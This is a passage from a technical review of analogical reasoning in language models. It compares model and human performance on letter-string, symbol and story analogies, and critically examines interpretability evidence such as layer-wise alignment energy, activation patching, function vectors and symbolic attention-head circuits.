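Neither side could examine GPT-3 itself, and OpenAI withdrew it before Lewis and Mitchell had finished their tests. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the original experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download. They confirmed the main effects for digit matrices and for stories, using a larger set of story problems. Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings. The original findings were therefore not unique to one company's model, but repeating the same kinds of problem can't show whether the models had learned them from text.

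Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared four models from 2024 with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved simple letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same problems in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
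|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models beat the children on the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children on symbols. Difficulty with counting doesn't fully explain this, because Claude 3.5 named nearby letters or symbols about equally well in all three lists, yet its analogies got worse. However, the models could write at most 10 tokens per answer, which left no room to work anything out. The experiment therefore measured what they could do immediately, whereas the children could take time to think.

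### Analogies from words to symbols

Another way to exclude recall is to invent analogies that nobody is likely to have written down. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) does this by pairing words with strings of symbols. In one problem, a horse is \*\*\*\*, an ant is !!!!!! and a chicken is !!. The number of symbols gives the number of legs, and the asterisk marks mammals, so a human is \*\*. The solver has to discover which of a horse's many properties matter.

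Claude 3 did about as well as students on all four versions of this task. When two properties mattered and neither was a number, GPT-4 scored about 70 percent and the students about 40 percent. GPT-4 scored only 20 to 30 percent when it had to produce the right number of symbols, which again suggests trouble with counting. Claude 3's result is probably the best evidence from before 2025 against simple recall, because the answers depend on pairings that the researchers made up.

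A second set of problems shows how a solver can succeed without the analogy. If a square is C C C, a rectangle is c c c and a circle is C C, then an oval should be c c. But the symbols alone give this away. When the researchers removed the words, people and GPT-4 still got about 90 percent right. They therefore built a version in which the symbols left four reasonable answers. People and Claude 3 got about 70 percent right, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B dropped to about 35 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. (Hill and colleagues had found the same weakness in their visual puzzles.)

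Even Claude 3 behaved differently from people. Changing the order of the pairs made it less accurate but didn't affect the students. Replacing the words with unrelated ones lowered the students' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and Claude 3's by about 50, even though the symbols still followed the pattern. The students evidently noticed that the words were useless and ignored them.

### What newer models have changed

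Language models can now solve analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did so at a human level in 2024 with code, and the leading models of late 2026 routinely reason at length and run code. The low scores came mostly from models that had to answer at once. Those scores still bear on the narrower question of whether a network can, like the small Transformers, find the answer without working it out in writing. They don't show what current models can do, though some recent work still uses them as evidence of that. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a 2026 review, bases its claim that language models fail at one-to-one mapping partly on a 2023 benchmark of GPT-4 and related models.

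When small models answer directly, their accuracy still varies between analogies. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two open models, Qwen 3-4B and one from Google's Gemma family, on three-letter strings. After two solved examples, both could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the one before it, as in b c d → a c d, was harder. The Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6 percent of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly. People write the alphabet forwards much more often than backwards, so we would expect this difference if the models drew on a memorised sequence. The test used the ordinary alphabet, so it can't exclude recall.

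Newer models still trail people on far analogies in Chen and colleagues' benchmark of 200 tasks. In one task, coloured cells stand for ice that melts when it touches hot water. As with the shuffled alphabets, some of the difficulty lies outside the analogy. Models did better on tasks about shapes, such as finding a cat's ears and tail, when they were given the grids as pictures instead of only as lists of numbers, as the researchers had expected. A procedure that made the models look for related concepts and reflect on their attempts also solved several tasks that direct prompting had not. Some tasks are hard for people too, and only one of six participants solved a puzzle based on Kepler's second law.

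### Two ways to reach the same answer

Even a test that completely ruled out recall would not show how a model finds the answer. A solver given t n j r could pair x with t, y with n, l with j and k with r, then apply the first string's change to the second, which is structure mapping in Gentner's sense. Or it could learn from the example that the last letter moves one step, find r in the list and copy the letter after it, which is a short chain of lookups. Both methods give t n j q, and both work in any alphabet.

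Wrong answers give a little more evidence of how a solver works. The answer t n j w suggests that the solver copied a letter, while t n j s suggests that it reverted to the ordinary alphabet. In the code experiment, 38 percent of GPT-4's errors followed a different but valid rule, close to the 39 percent that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. But similar errors can come from different processes. GPT-4's code shows part of its process, which looks like both analogy and chaining because GPT-4 first restated the letters as numbers and then calculated the answer step by step.

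The two sides agree on this limit. Lewis and Mitchell say that their tests don't examine how people or models form their answers, and Webb and colleagues say that a full account requires looking at the mechanisms inside the models.

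## Whether pretrained models show the same signatures

To test whether pretrained models handle analogy as the small models do, Minegishi and colleagues put a miniature version of the two-domain task into a prompt for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the later layers, the vectors of counterparts moved closer together at about the point where the model began to favour the right answer. The group concludes that pretrained models also have the mechanism it found in the small models. The measurements are compatible with that conclusion, but also with simpler explanations.

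### An analogy in one line

The main prompt has four parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| First domain | e1 a e2, e1 b e3 |
| Second domain | e6 a e4, e6 b e7 |
| Solved pair | e1 ~ e6 |
| Question | e3 ~ e |

The original prompt is a single line, with one sentence for each domain and angle brackets around each entity. In the first domain, relation a leads from e1 to e2 and relation b from e1 to e3. The second domain has the same pattern. The tilde replaces the mapping token f, so e1 corresponds to e6, and the model has to supply the counterpart of e3. The answer is 7, because b leads from e6 to e7. The group numbered the entities so that adding a fixed amount would not work (6 is five more than 1, but 7 is four more than 3). The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about these two domains only from the prompt.

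The researchers tracked the answer through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output weights to a middle layer's hidden state to show which answer is most probable at that point. They also computed the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between counterparts, at every layer. In both Gemma models, the energy began to fall in the later layers while the probability of the answer 7 rose rapidly. Plots of the smaller model's hidden states show little correspondence between the domains at layer 7 and a clear correspondence at layer 21.

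The group found the same pattern in Llama models and in prompts with four, five or seven entities per domain. With more entities, the probability of the right answer peaked in later layers. The researchers see a parallel with the small models, which took longer to learn the analogy when the domains were larger.

They also tested the larger Gemma model on E-KAR, a benchmark of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. Each question gives a pair of items, and the model has to choose another pair with the same relation, such as "spoon and silverware" to match "bowl and dish". Here they measured the energy between the given pair and the correct option. This energy fell with depth, and the probability of the correct option rose afterwards.

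The logit lens can miss information that a middle layer encodes differently from the last layer. The group therefore also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the right option. The probe's probability for that option rose as energy fell, usually earlier than the logit lens showed.

### Training steps and layers

In the small model, alignment develops over training steps, while in Gemma and Llama it develops from layer to layer. Training changes the small model's stored embeddings, and the change remains for every later question. When Gemma processes a prompt, its weights stay the same and only its temporary hidden states change. The pairing of e3 with e7 exists only in that prompt, so pretraining can't have aligned their embeddings for it.

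Minegishi and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning from a prompt had effects resembling those of gradient descent. If that happened here, successive layers could act like training steps. But they did not test whether Gemma's layers do anything like gradient descent on this task.

The order of events also differs. The small model's embeddings are already aligned before it processes a question, so its single layer only has to use them. In Gemma, the alignment and the answer to the main prompt emerge in the same late layers. Attention can use the vectors of e3 and e7 only after earlier layers have produced them, so if the alignment and the answer emerge together, the alignment may come too late to be the cause. On E-KAR the energy falls first, which fits the group's account better, although the probe suggests the answer is available earlier than the logit lens indicates.

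The group repeated only one of its three small-model measurements, energy, in the pretrained models. It did not report how strongly the tilde attends to e3, or whether the tilde's vector points in the direction from e3 to e7. So these experiments provide no direct evidence that Gemma answers by adding a fixed displacement, which is the most specific part of the small-model account.

The two kinds of model also need very different amounts of evidence. The small model never learned the analogy when its training data contained a single analogical fact, but Gemma, given a single solved pair, e1 ~ e6, assigns the right answer a probability of 0.74. Gemma must be relying on skills from pretraining, perhaps including a general ability to continue patterns of symbols. The comparison supports the claim that counterparts have relatively close vectors when either kind of model answers correctly. It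 doesn't establish that the vectors became close for the same reason or that both models use them in the same way.

### Four wordings of the same question

Gemma's success depends heavily on how the researchers write the prompt. They report the smaller model's probabilities for four wordings:

| Wording | Right answer | Its probability | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main prompt | 7 | 0.74 | 7 |
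| The second domain is e4, e5 and e6, and e4 is the counterpart of e1 | 6 | 0.71 | 6 |
| As in the main prompt, but r12 and r23 replace the labels a and b, and f replaces the tilde | 7 | 0.27 | 6 |
| As in the main prompt, but each entity is only a number, without the letter e or the angle brackets | 7 | 0.09 | 6 |

The group rejected the second wording for its main experiments because a model could solve it by adding 3. The third wording uses the same notation as the small models' task. The researchers suspect that the model struggles with it because the letters e, r and f have misleading associations from pretraining and because it splits labels such as r12 into several tokens. The letter e is unlikely to be the cause, since it also appears in the two successful prompts. The label r23 may be more of a problem, because it looks like a link from e2 to e3 but leads from e1 to e3.

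In both failures, the model's top answer was 6, the entity that followed the mapping symbol in the solved pair, with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.46. A model that repeats what followed the same symbol last time would give this answer, so the failures look like copying.

A model could have a genuine mechanism for analogy and still fail because it doesn't recognise the entities in an unusual format. But the third prompt differs from the first only in the symbols for the relations and the mapping, and that change cut the probability by almost two thirds. The table also reports only one numbering of the entities for each wording. Averaging over many numberings would show how much of the 0.74 depends on these particular digits.

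### Shorter routes to the answer

The following analysis is an inference from the prompts, not a finding of the paper. The main prompt can be solved with two lookups:

1. Find the label that comes before e3 in the first domain. It is b.
2. Find the entity that comes after b in the second domain. It is e7.

This method uses the shared label but never compares the two patterns of relations. It works without matching e1 to e6, as long as the model takes the answer from the other domain. The small models' task has the same weakness because its labels are nearly unique within each domain, but a small model would have to retrieve a stored fact in reverse to find the label. Gemma's prompt contains the fact, and attention can link the second mention of e3 to the first. Position is another shortcut, since e3 and e7 both come last in their sentences.

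The longer prompts are even easier to solve without an analogy. With four entities per domain, the relations a, b and c lead from e1 to e2, e3 and e4, and from e6 to e5, e7 and e8. The prompt then pairs e1 with e6, e2 with e5 and e3 with e7, and asks for the counterpart of e4. Three of the four counterparts have already appeared after a tilde, which leaves only 8. Counting also works, because the step from 3 to 7 is the same as from 4 to 8. In the prompt with five entities, the last counterparts are 8, 9 and 10, and in the one with seven they run from 10 to 14. The longer prompts bring back the kind of number pattern the group had tried to avoid.

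Scoring the larger numbers is also less straightforward. Gemma splits r12 into pieces that include a separate 1 and 2, so it presumably splits 14 the same way. The first digit of 14 would then fit 10, 11, 12 or 13 equally well. The paper doesn't explain how such answers were scored.

These complications make the shift to later layers hard to interpret. The seven-entity prompt has larger domains than the main prompt, but it also has more text, more shortcuts, and six solved pairs instead of one. The peak may come later because a harder analogy needs deeper computation, but the other differences could also explain it.

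A stricter prompt would use the same label more than once, for example

e1 a e2, e2 a e3. e4 a e7, e6 a e4. e1 ~ e6, e3 ~ e

Relation a leads from e1 through e2 to e3, and from e6 through e4 to e7, so the answer is again e7. The label before e3 is a, but in the second domain both e7 and e4 come after a, so the two lookups don't determine the answer. Elimination leaves the same two candidates, and copying the last entity of the second sentence gives e4, which is wrong. This prompt would therefore exclude the simplest shortcuts, but not chaining, because the model could still start from e6 and follow a twice.

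### What a fall in energy can mean

Minegishi and colleagues computed the energy only for correct pairs, and did not compare it with the energy of wrong pairs, such as e3 with e4, or divide it by the total distance between all the entities. If all the entities' vectors moved closer together, the reported energy would fall even if counterparts were no closer to each other than to anything else. Comparing with wrong pairs matters because unrelated items can also have similar vectors, as in the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of Xu and colleagues. Minegishi and colleagues examined the effect of vector length only in the small model.

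A general convergence, with the averaged vectors of all six entities becoming more alike towards the end of the network, is plausible because of how Gemma tokenizes the entities. It splits each one into an opening bracket, the letter e, a number and a closing bracket, and the researchers averaged the hidden states of these pieces. Only the number differs between entities. The last layers also prepare the model's prediction of the next token, which is often the same for every entity because an e follows the opening bracket and a closing bracket follows the number.

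Changes in vector length could work in the opposite direction. In Park and colleagues' plots of Llama-3.1-8B, the words' positions along the main directions of variation span about one unit in the first layer and about 30 in layer 30. If Gemma's vectors spread out in the same way, energy fell despite this growth, which would make the fall more impressive. The plots of Gemma's hidden states are better evidence than the energy curve because they show the entities still apart at layer 21, with the two domains in a similar arrangement. However, each domain has only three entities, which form a triangle, and two triangles can easily look alike.

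Even if counterparts turned out to be closer than wrong pairs, the two lookups could produce this alignment without a separate mechanism for analogy. Both e3 and e7 come after b, while e2 and e4 come after a. If attention adds information about the preceding label to each entity's vector, the counterparts would become more alike. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how the smaller Gemma model learns from examples in a prompt, and found that the vectors of later examples contain information from earlier ones. The vector of e7 could therefore also contain information about e3.

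The group's materials would allow two checks. E-KAR includes wrong answer options, so researchers could test whether the energy falls further for the right option than for the wrong ones. They could also measure the energy in the two wordings where Gemma's top answer was wrong. If it fell just as much there, the drop would not be a sign of a successful analogy.

Dividing the energy by the overall spread of the vectors does not solve every problem. Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured this corrected energy while Llama-3.1-8B processed a random walk on a ring of words. Alignment was expected to lower it, but it rose from 0.785 in a short text to 0.828 after 1,400 words, although the ring had become clearly visible in the plots by then. The rise is small compared with the reported uncertainty of 0.076.

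The linear probe has a different limitation, because it can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the task in a prompt with 100 percent accuracy, but transplanting the hidden state from any one of the probed positions did not transfer the task at any of the 28 layers.

### Familiar words in an unfamiliar arrangement

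Park and colleagues provide better evidence that pretrained models can rearrange their vectors to fit a prompt. Their prompts gave familiar words new neighbours on a hidden graph. In one example, the graph was a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. At layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two words' vectors were still close together, as we would expect from their ordinary meanings. By layer 26, they were almost opposite each other, as on the ring.

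The new context doesn't always override the words' ordinary meanings. When the researchers put the days of the week in a new order, the usual weekly cycle still dominated the two main directions of variation, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. They obtained similar results for their other graphs with both Gemma models that Minegishi's group later used. Because the raw energy would be zero if every word had the same vector, they also repeated the energy measurement after centring the vectors and scaling them by their variation. The results were noisier but followed a similar pattern.

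These experiments make it plausible that structure can emerge over layers, but they don't involve matching two domains. On the hidden graphs, the energy connects words that repeatedly appear next to each other in the prompt. In the analogy prompt, it connects e3 with e7, which never appear next to each other, so the model has to infer the link from the shared label or the pattern of relations.

Park's group also considered whether Llama was simply copying neighbours from earlier in the text. If a prompt draws l words at random from n equally likely ones, a given word has appeared with probability

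1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

With 50 words on the graph and 100 words of text, this is 0.87, so a model that copied perfectly after a single occurrence would soon be accurate. Llama improved more slowly and in two phases, which the researchers took as evidence against copying. But the formula describes perfect copying, and a model that copies unreliably at first could also improve slowly.

### Whether models use the rearranged vectors

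*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* supports the copying explanation and treats the grid in the model's vectors as a by-product. Arditi tested both the heads that retrieve what followed the current word earlier in the text and the heads that mix in the previous word's vector. Switching off the 32 strongest heads of the second kind lowered accuracy from about 90 to 30 percent and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85 percent. The heads that produce the geometry are also necessary for copying, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the geometry itself is useful.

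To separate the two, Ransome removed the three dimensions of Llama's hidden states that best captured the grid (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*). The probability the model gave to valid neighbours fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Switching off 32 copying heads instead reduced the probability to 28 percent. Doing both left it at 20 percent, barely above the 18.8 percent expected by chance. The model evidently uses information in the grid dimensions, but most of its success depends on the copying heads.

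Kowalyshyn and colleagues also conclude that copying and a representation of the whole structure work together. When they mixed equal parts of grid walks and ring walks over the same words, both shapes appeared in the hidden states, in separate directions. They also moved the hidden state at the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk ending at the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring walk. However, the transplanted state may already have contained a prediction copied from the grid walk, so this second finding is weaker evidence for a representation of the whole structure.

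In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the shape of the arrangement more closely. They fitted a curved surface to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for a 5-by-5 grid of words, then moved the hidden state from one grid position to another. Moving along the surface shifted the model's predictions smoothly through the positions in between, and a vertical move left the horizontal position almost unchanged. When they moved in a straight line instead, the predictions jumped from one end to the other. This is good evidence that the geometry affects what the model predicts, but it doesn't count against the small model's addition, because both routes end at the same vector and a mapping token only has to reach the endpoint.

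An arrangement that helps the model continue a random walk may be of little use for anything else. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if it plays no causal role in the model's response. They found that open models predicted valid neighbours reliably when the walk was at the start of the model's own answer, but did poorly when it was in the user's message. The hidden states reflected the graph equally well in both cases.

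These models also largely failed to apply a new rule to a grid they had inferred from a walk. Difficulty with the rule itself can't fully explain this, because accuracy was much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, with some open models above 75 percent on the smaller grid. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

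Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reason in writing before they answered. Some applied such rules with moderate success to words arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The researchers also tested two Gemini models with explicit coordinates, and both were then almost perfect. For these models, too, the hard part was turning a long list of neighbours into a usable map.

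## What interventions show about analogy in pretrained models

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the answer changes. Minegishi and colleagues leave such tests for future work, but other groups have run them on simpler analogies in pretrained models, mostly using attention knockout or activation patching.

Attention knockout blocks attention from one position in the text to another. Given "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", a model should predict George Orwell at the final "to". Researchers can set the attention weight from that position to "Jane Austen" to zero in some of the layers. If the answer changes, the model was using information that passed directly from "Jane Austen" to the final position in those layers.

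Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts. One gives the examples hot → cold and big → small, then asks about "clean". The other gives house → cold and eagle → small, so its examples show no consistent relation. If copying an attention head's output from the first run into the second makes the answer "dirty" more likely, that head's output helps convey the relation "opposite of".

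Both methods can show that a state affects the answer. Finding out what the state represents takes further experiments.

### Completing "A is to B as C is to D"

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied questions like the one about 1984, in which the model must supply D. They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 50,000 analogies built from a database of related pairs. They left out relations with several possible answers, such as "interested in", and relations that change over time, such as "head of state".

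They then filtered the analogies separately for each model. To rule out missing knowledge, they kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". To rule out shortcuts, they dropped it if the model still answered "George Orwell" when the prompt omitted Jane Austen or the whole first pair. From the rest, they sampled 500 analogies that the model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

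The filtered collections contained 1,733 to 2,600 analogies per model, and the models got 43 to 57 percent of them right. So they often failed even though they could state both facts. The filters don't rule out one shortcut, because they don't include a test with only A missing. "Jane Austen" alone suggests that the answer is a writer, which may be enough to get from 1984 to Orwell.

In the knockout experiment, the researchers blocked the final position from reading A, B, "as" or C, in about a fifth of the layers at a time. Blocking A made little difference. Blocking B or C in the middle-to-upper layers clearly reduced accuracy on the analogies the model had originally got right, and changed many of its answers to those it had got wrong. This is causal evidence that the final position needs to read B and C in those layers. The result for C is unsurprising, because the answer depends on which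 book C names, such as 1984. The result for B is more informative, but it fits two explanations. B's hidden state may already contain the relation between A and B, or the model may be using only the fact that Jane Austen is a writer.

To find out what these states contain, Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to put a hidden state into words. They wrote a new prompt with examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", ending in "Persuasion is to x". They then replaced the hidden state of x with the one for "Jane Austen" from the original question and checked whether the model continued with "author of". In the middle-to-upper layers, this recovered the relation from the hidden states of B and C much less often when the model had got the analogy wrong than when it had got it right. Facts about the individual entities were about as easy to recover in either case.

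Although the method involves patching, it shows what the model can generate from a state in a new prompt, not how the model used that state in the original question, so the finding is not causal. The new prompt also supplies a lot of information. The one for B names A, and the one for C names the right answer, D. If the state merely identifies Jane Austen, the model can work out her relation to *Persuasion* while processing the new prompt. That wouldn't by itself explain the difference between questions answered correctly and incorrectly, but the two groups might also contain different relations, some of which are easier to put into words.

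### Repairing wrong answers

Lee and colleagues next tried to correct the model's errors on three relations, "author of", "composer of" and "official language of". They first replaced A and B with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had completed correctly. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the hidden state of B into the position of "as", the word that links the two pairs. They chose "as" because blocking it in the early to middle layers often changed the model's wrong answers.

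| | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining errors fixed by patching | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Errors fixed in total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The researchers conclude that models have trouble both extracting a relation and applying it. They cite earlier work that found people mostly have trouble extracting it.

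Both repairs are causal in the sense that a deliberate change produced the new answers. But the first changes the question, not the model's internal state, and it doesn't prove that the old pair caused the error. Some of the wrong answers may have scored only slightly above the right ones, so that almost any new pair would have corrected them. Swapping in pairs from other failed analogies would show how often this happens.

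The reported patching effect is probably exaggerated. The researchers tried copying the state of B at every layer into "as" at every layer, which makes 1,600 combinations in a 40-layer model such as Llama-2-13B, and reported the combination that fixed the most errors. Some combinations will do well by luck, so a fair estimate would choose the layers using half of the errors and measure the effect on the other half. Copying in the state of an unrelated word would also show how much of the benefit depends on B.

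Patching helped most when it copied B's state from an early or middle layer into an early layer at the word "as", which left the model many layers in which to use the information. Models fail at two-step chaining in a similar way when they find the middle entity but don't use it in later layers, and running the same layers twice can help.

### Matching two stories

An analogy between stories requires matching several elements at once, which is closer to what Gentner means by structure mapping. Lee and colleagues used 360 questions in which the model had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a source story. The wrong story shared many nouns with the source. The model answered each question twice, with the order of the options swapped, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen scored 42, 61 and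 55 percent.

To measure how well two stories match inside the model, the researchers defined a Mutual Alignment Score (MAS). For each token in one story, they found the token in the other whose hidden state had the highest cosine similarity. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's closest token. If the stories have m and n tokens, then

MAS = (number of mutual best matches) / min(m, n).

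Suppose one story is about water flowing through a pipe into a house, and the other is about air flowing through the windpipe into the lungs. With three words from each and some invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| pipe | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| house | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.9** |

Water and air are each other's closest words, as are house and lungs. Pipe is closest to lungs, but lungs is closer to house, so pipe has no mutual match. The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

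When a model chose the right story, the source had a higher MAS with that story than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor had the higher score in most layers. This comparison with a wrong alternative is an advantage over the energy measure of Minegishi and colleagues, who tracked it across layers only for correct pairs. But MAS counts matches whether or not they make sense, so it would be just as high if water matched lungs and house matched air. The evidence is also only correlational, because the researchers didn't change the alignment to see whether the model's choice would change too.

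Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell analogous pairs of stories from pairs that only shared nouns. In layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, the probes averaged 82.9 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. This evidence isn't causal either, and a probe might succeed without detecting any analogy. The distractors share nouns with the source and the analogous stories mostly don't, so a probe could learn that little overlap means "analogous". The original questions also included two randomly chosen stories, which the researchers removed. Testing the probes on those stories would help, because they share few nouns with the source but aren't analogous to it.

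### Function vectors

If a model extracts a relation and then applies it, researchers might be able to take the relation out and use it elsewhere. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* with tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. They gave the model prompts with several solved examples and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to obscure the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The heads that most helped restore the right answer were largely the same across tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they used the top 10 of its 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

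Adding this vector to the hidden state at the end of a prompt with no examples made the model perform the task. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer after ten examples. Across 20 new prompt formats, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 6.2 to 40.0 percent. With a vector added, the model continued 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x 67.7 percent of the time, up from 0.3 percent.

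A function vector does something different from the fixed displacement that seems to link the two domains in the small models. If adding v turned the vector for hot into the one for cold, and also did the reverse, then

hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot.

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero, yet the vector for "opposite" works. It also loses most of its effect when researchers add it in the late layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers later computations rather than leading straight to the answer. Researchers could use the same algebra to test the small models, whose training data uses the mapping token f only from the first domain to the second. If they also trained the models on the reverse facts with the same token, such as "p f a" alongside "a f p", a single displacement could no longer explain success.

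Function vectors can form analogies with one another. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent with ten solved examples. The same arithmetic failed for opposites, where the vector reached 7 percent and the examples 25 percent.

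The vectors can be found in more than one way. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) obtained them without a patching search, from how each head's output differs from a predicted average. But an analogy normally gives a single pair rather than a long list of examples. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) describes a procedure for this case. Given nose : scent, it tries a set of known relation vectors and gives more weight to those that make "scent" more likely after "nose". It then adds the weighted mixture while the model completes antenna : ?. This follows "extract, then apply" literally, but the researchers' procedure does the extracting, so it doesn't show whether the model would extract the relation by itself.

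### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues doubted that function vectors represent relations abstractly. For the same relation, the function vector from ordinary questions was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice questions. They therefore looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across question formats, and summed the outputs of the best few to get a concept vector.

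To test both kinds of vector, they wrote prompts that mixed two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French, and tried to push the model towards opposites. In a follow-up on four models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give the example of "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows which token gained most when they added a vector for "opposite", in percentage points:

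| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| French questions | su, as in the French *sucré* (+31) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The function vector carries over its original format, while the concept vector has much the same effect across formats. But this result comes from one query, at the layer where each vector worked best. Over all the tests, concept vectors were more consistent across formats but usually had smaller effects. In the 2025 experiments, vectors of either kind had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice questions.

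Concept vectors also work poorly when the prompt contains no examples. In that setting, they produced the right answer only 14 percent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about 50 and 58 percent for function vectors. The two kinds of vector come from sets of attention heads that barely overlap. Concept vectors may detect a relation that function vectors then carry out, or they may belong to a backup mechanism. Opiełka and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

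Other evidence suggests that function vectors are less tied to format. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found no significant difference in six models between moving a function vector to a similar style of prompt and to a different one, such as from natural to symbolic wording. The results may be compatible, because multiple choice also changes the required answer from a word to the letter of an option.

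Opiełka and colleagues found no heads that consistently represented "next" or "previous". No head scored above 0.16 for these relations, while the best head for relations such as "opposite" scored 0.75. The larger Llama still got 98 percent right on familiar lists such as the days of the week, so it could apply "next" without a general representation that their method could detect, though the method would miss a non-linear one.

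### Roles in place of words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied patterns of random words. After "lamp river lamp" and "cup stone cup", which follow the pattern ABA, the sequence "door cloud" should continue with "door". If the examples were "lamp river river" and "cup stone stone", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "cloud". Because the words are random, associations between them don't help. Llama3-70B got 95 percent of such problems right.

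The researchers propose that the model works in three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in an example and mark the third word as an A or a B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the marks in the examples to predict whether the missing word is an A or a B.
3. Heads in the later layers retrieve the actual word that has this role.

They tested the first stage with pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". The third word is the same in both, but it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. Copying the outputs of certain early heads at that word from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the source prompt's pattern. Similar patches identified the heads for the later stages. When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one stage, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to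 zero. They had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same result. This is strong causal evidence, but only for this one task.

The outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the marks are not perfectly abstract. The middle heads are also largely the ones that produce function vectors (the two scores correlate at 0.82), so they might be sensitive to prompt format too, which Yang and colleagues kept fixed while varying the words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* extends the test to letter strings such as a b c → a b d and finds the same three stages. The leading heads in the second and third stages were the same for both tasks, while those in the first stage differed. A model may therefore have several ways to recognise a relation but use the same mechanism to apply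 it.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small, 12-layer Transformers from scratch on these word patterns. The models developed heads like those of the first stage, but not like those of the other two. At the final position, they seemed to store the two candidate words in separate directions, then rotate them, depending on the pattern, so that the right one became the output. The evidence for the rotation is mostly correlational. So even on almost the same task, a small model and a large one can share only part of a mechanism. Li and Webb suspect that training on more varied rules would produce the missing heads.

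They also swapped the marks for A and B and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. With a vocabulary of 500 words or more, it switched almost every time. With 100 words, it switched only 5 percent of the time, although that model had also learned to solve held-out problems. It evidently used another method, so good performance on held-out problems doesn't reveal which mechanism a model uses.

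### Whether a series of stages is a chain

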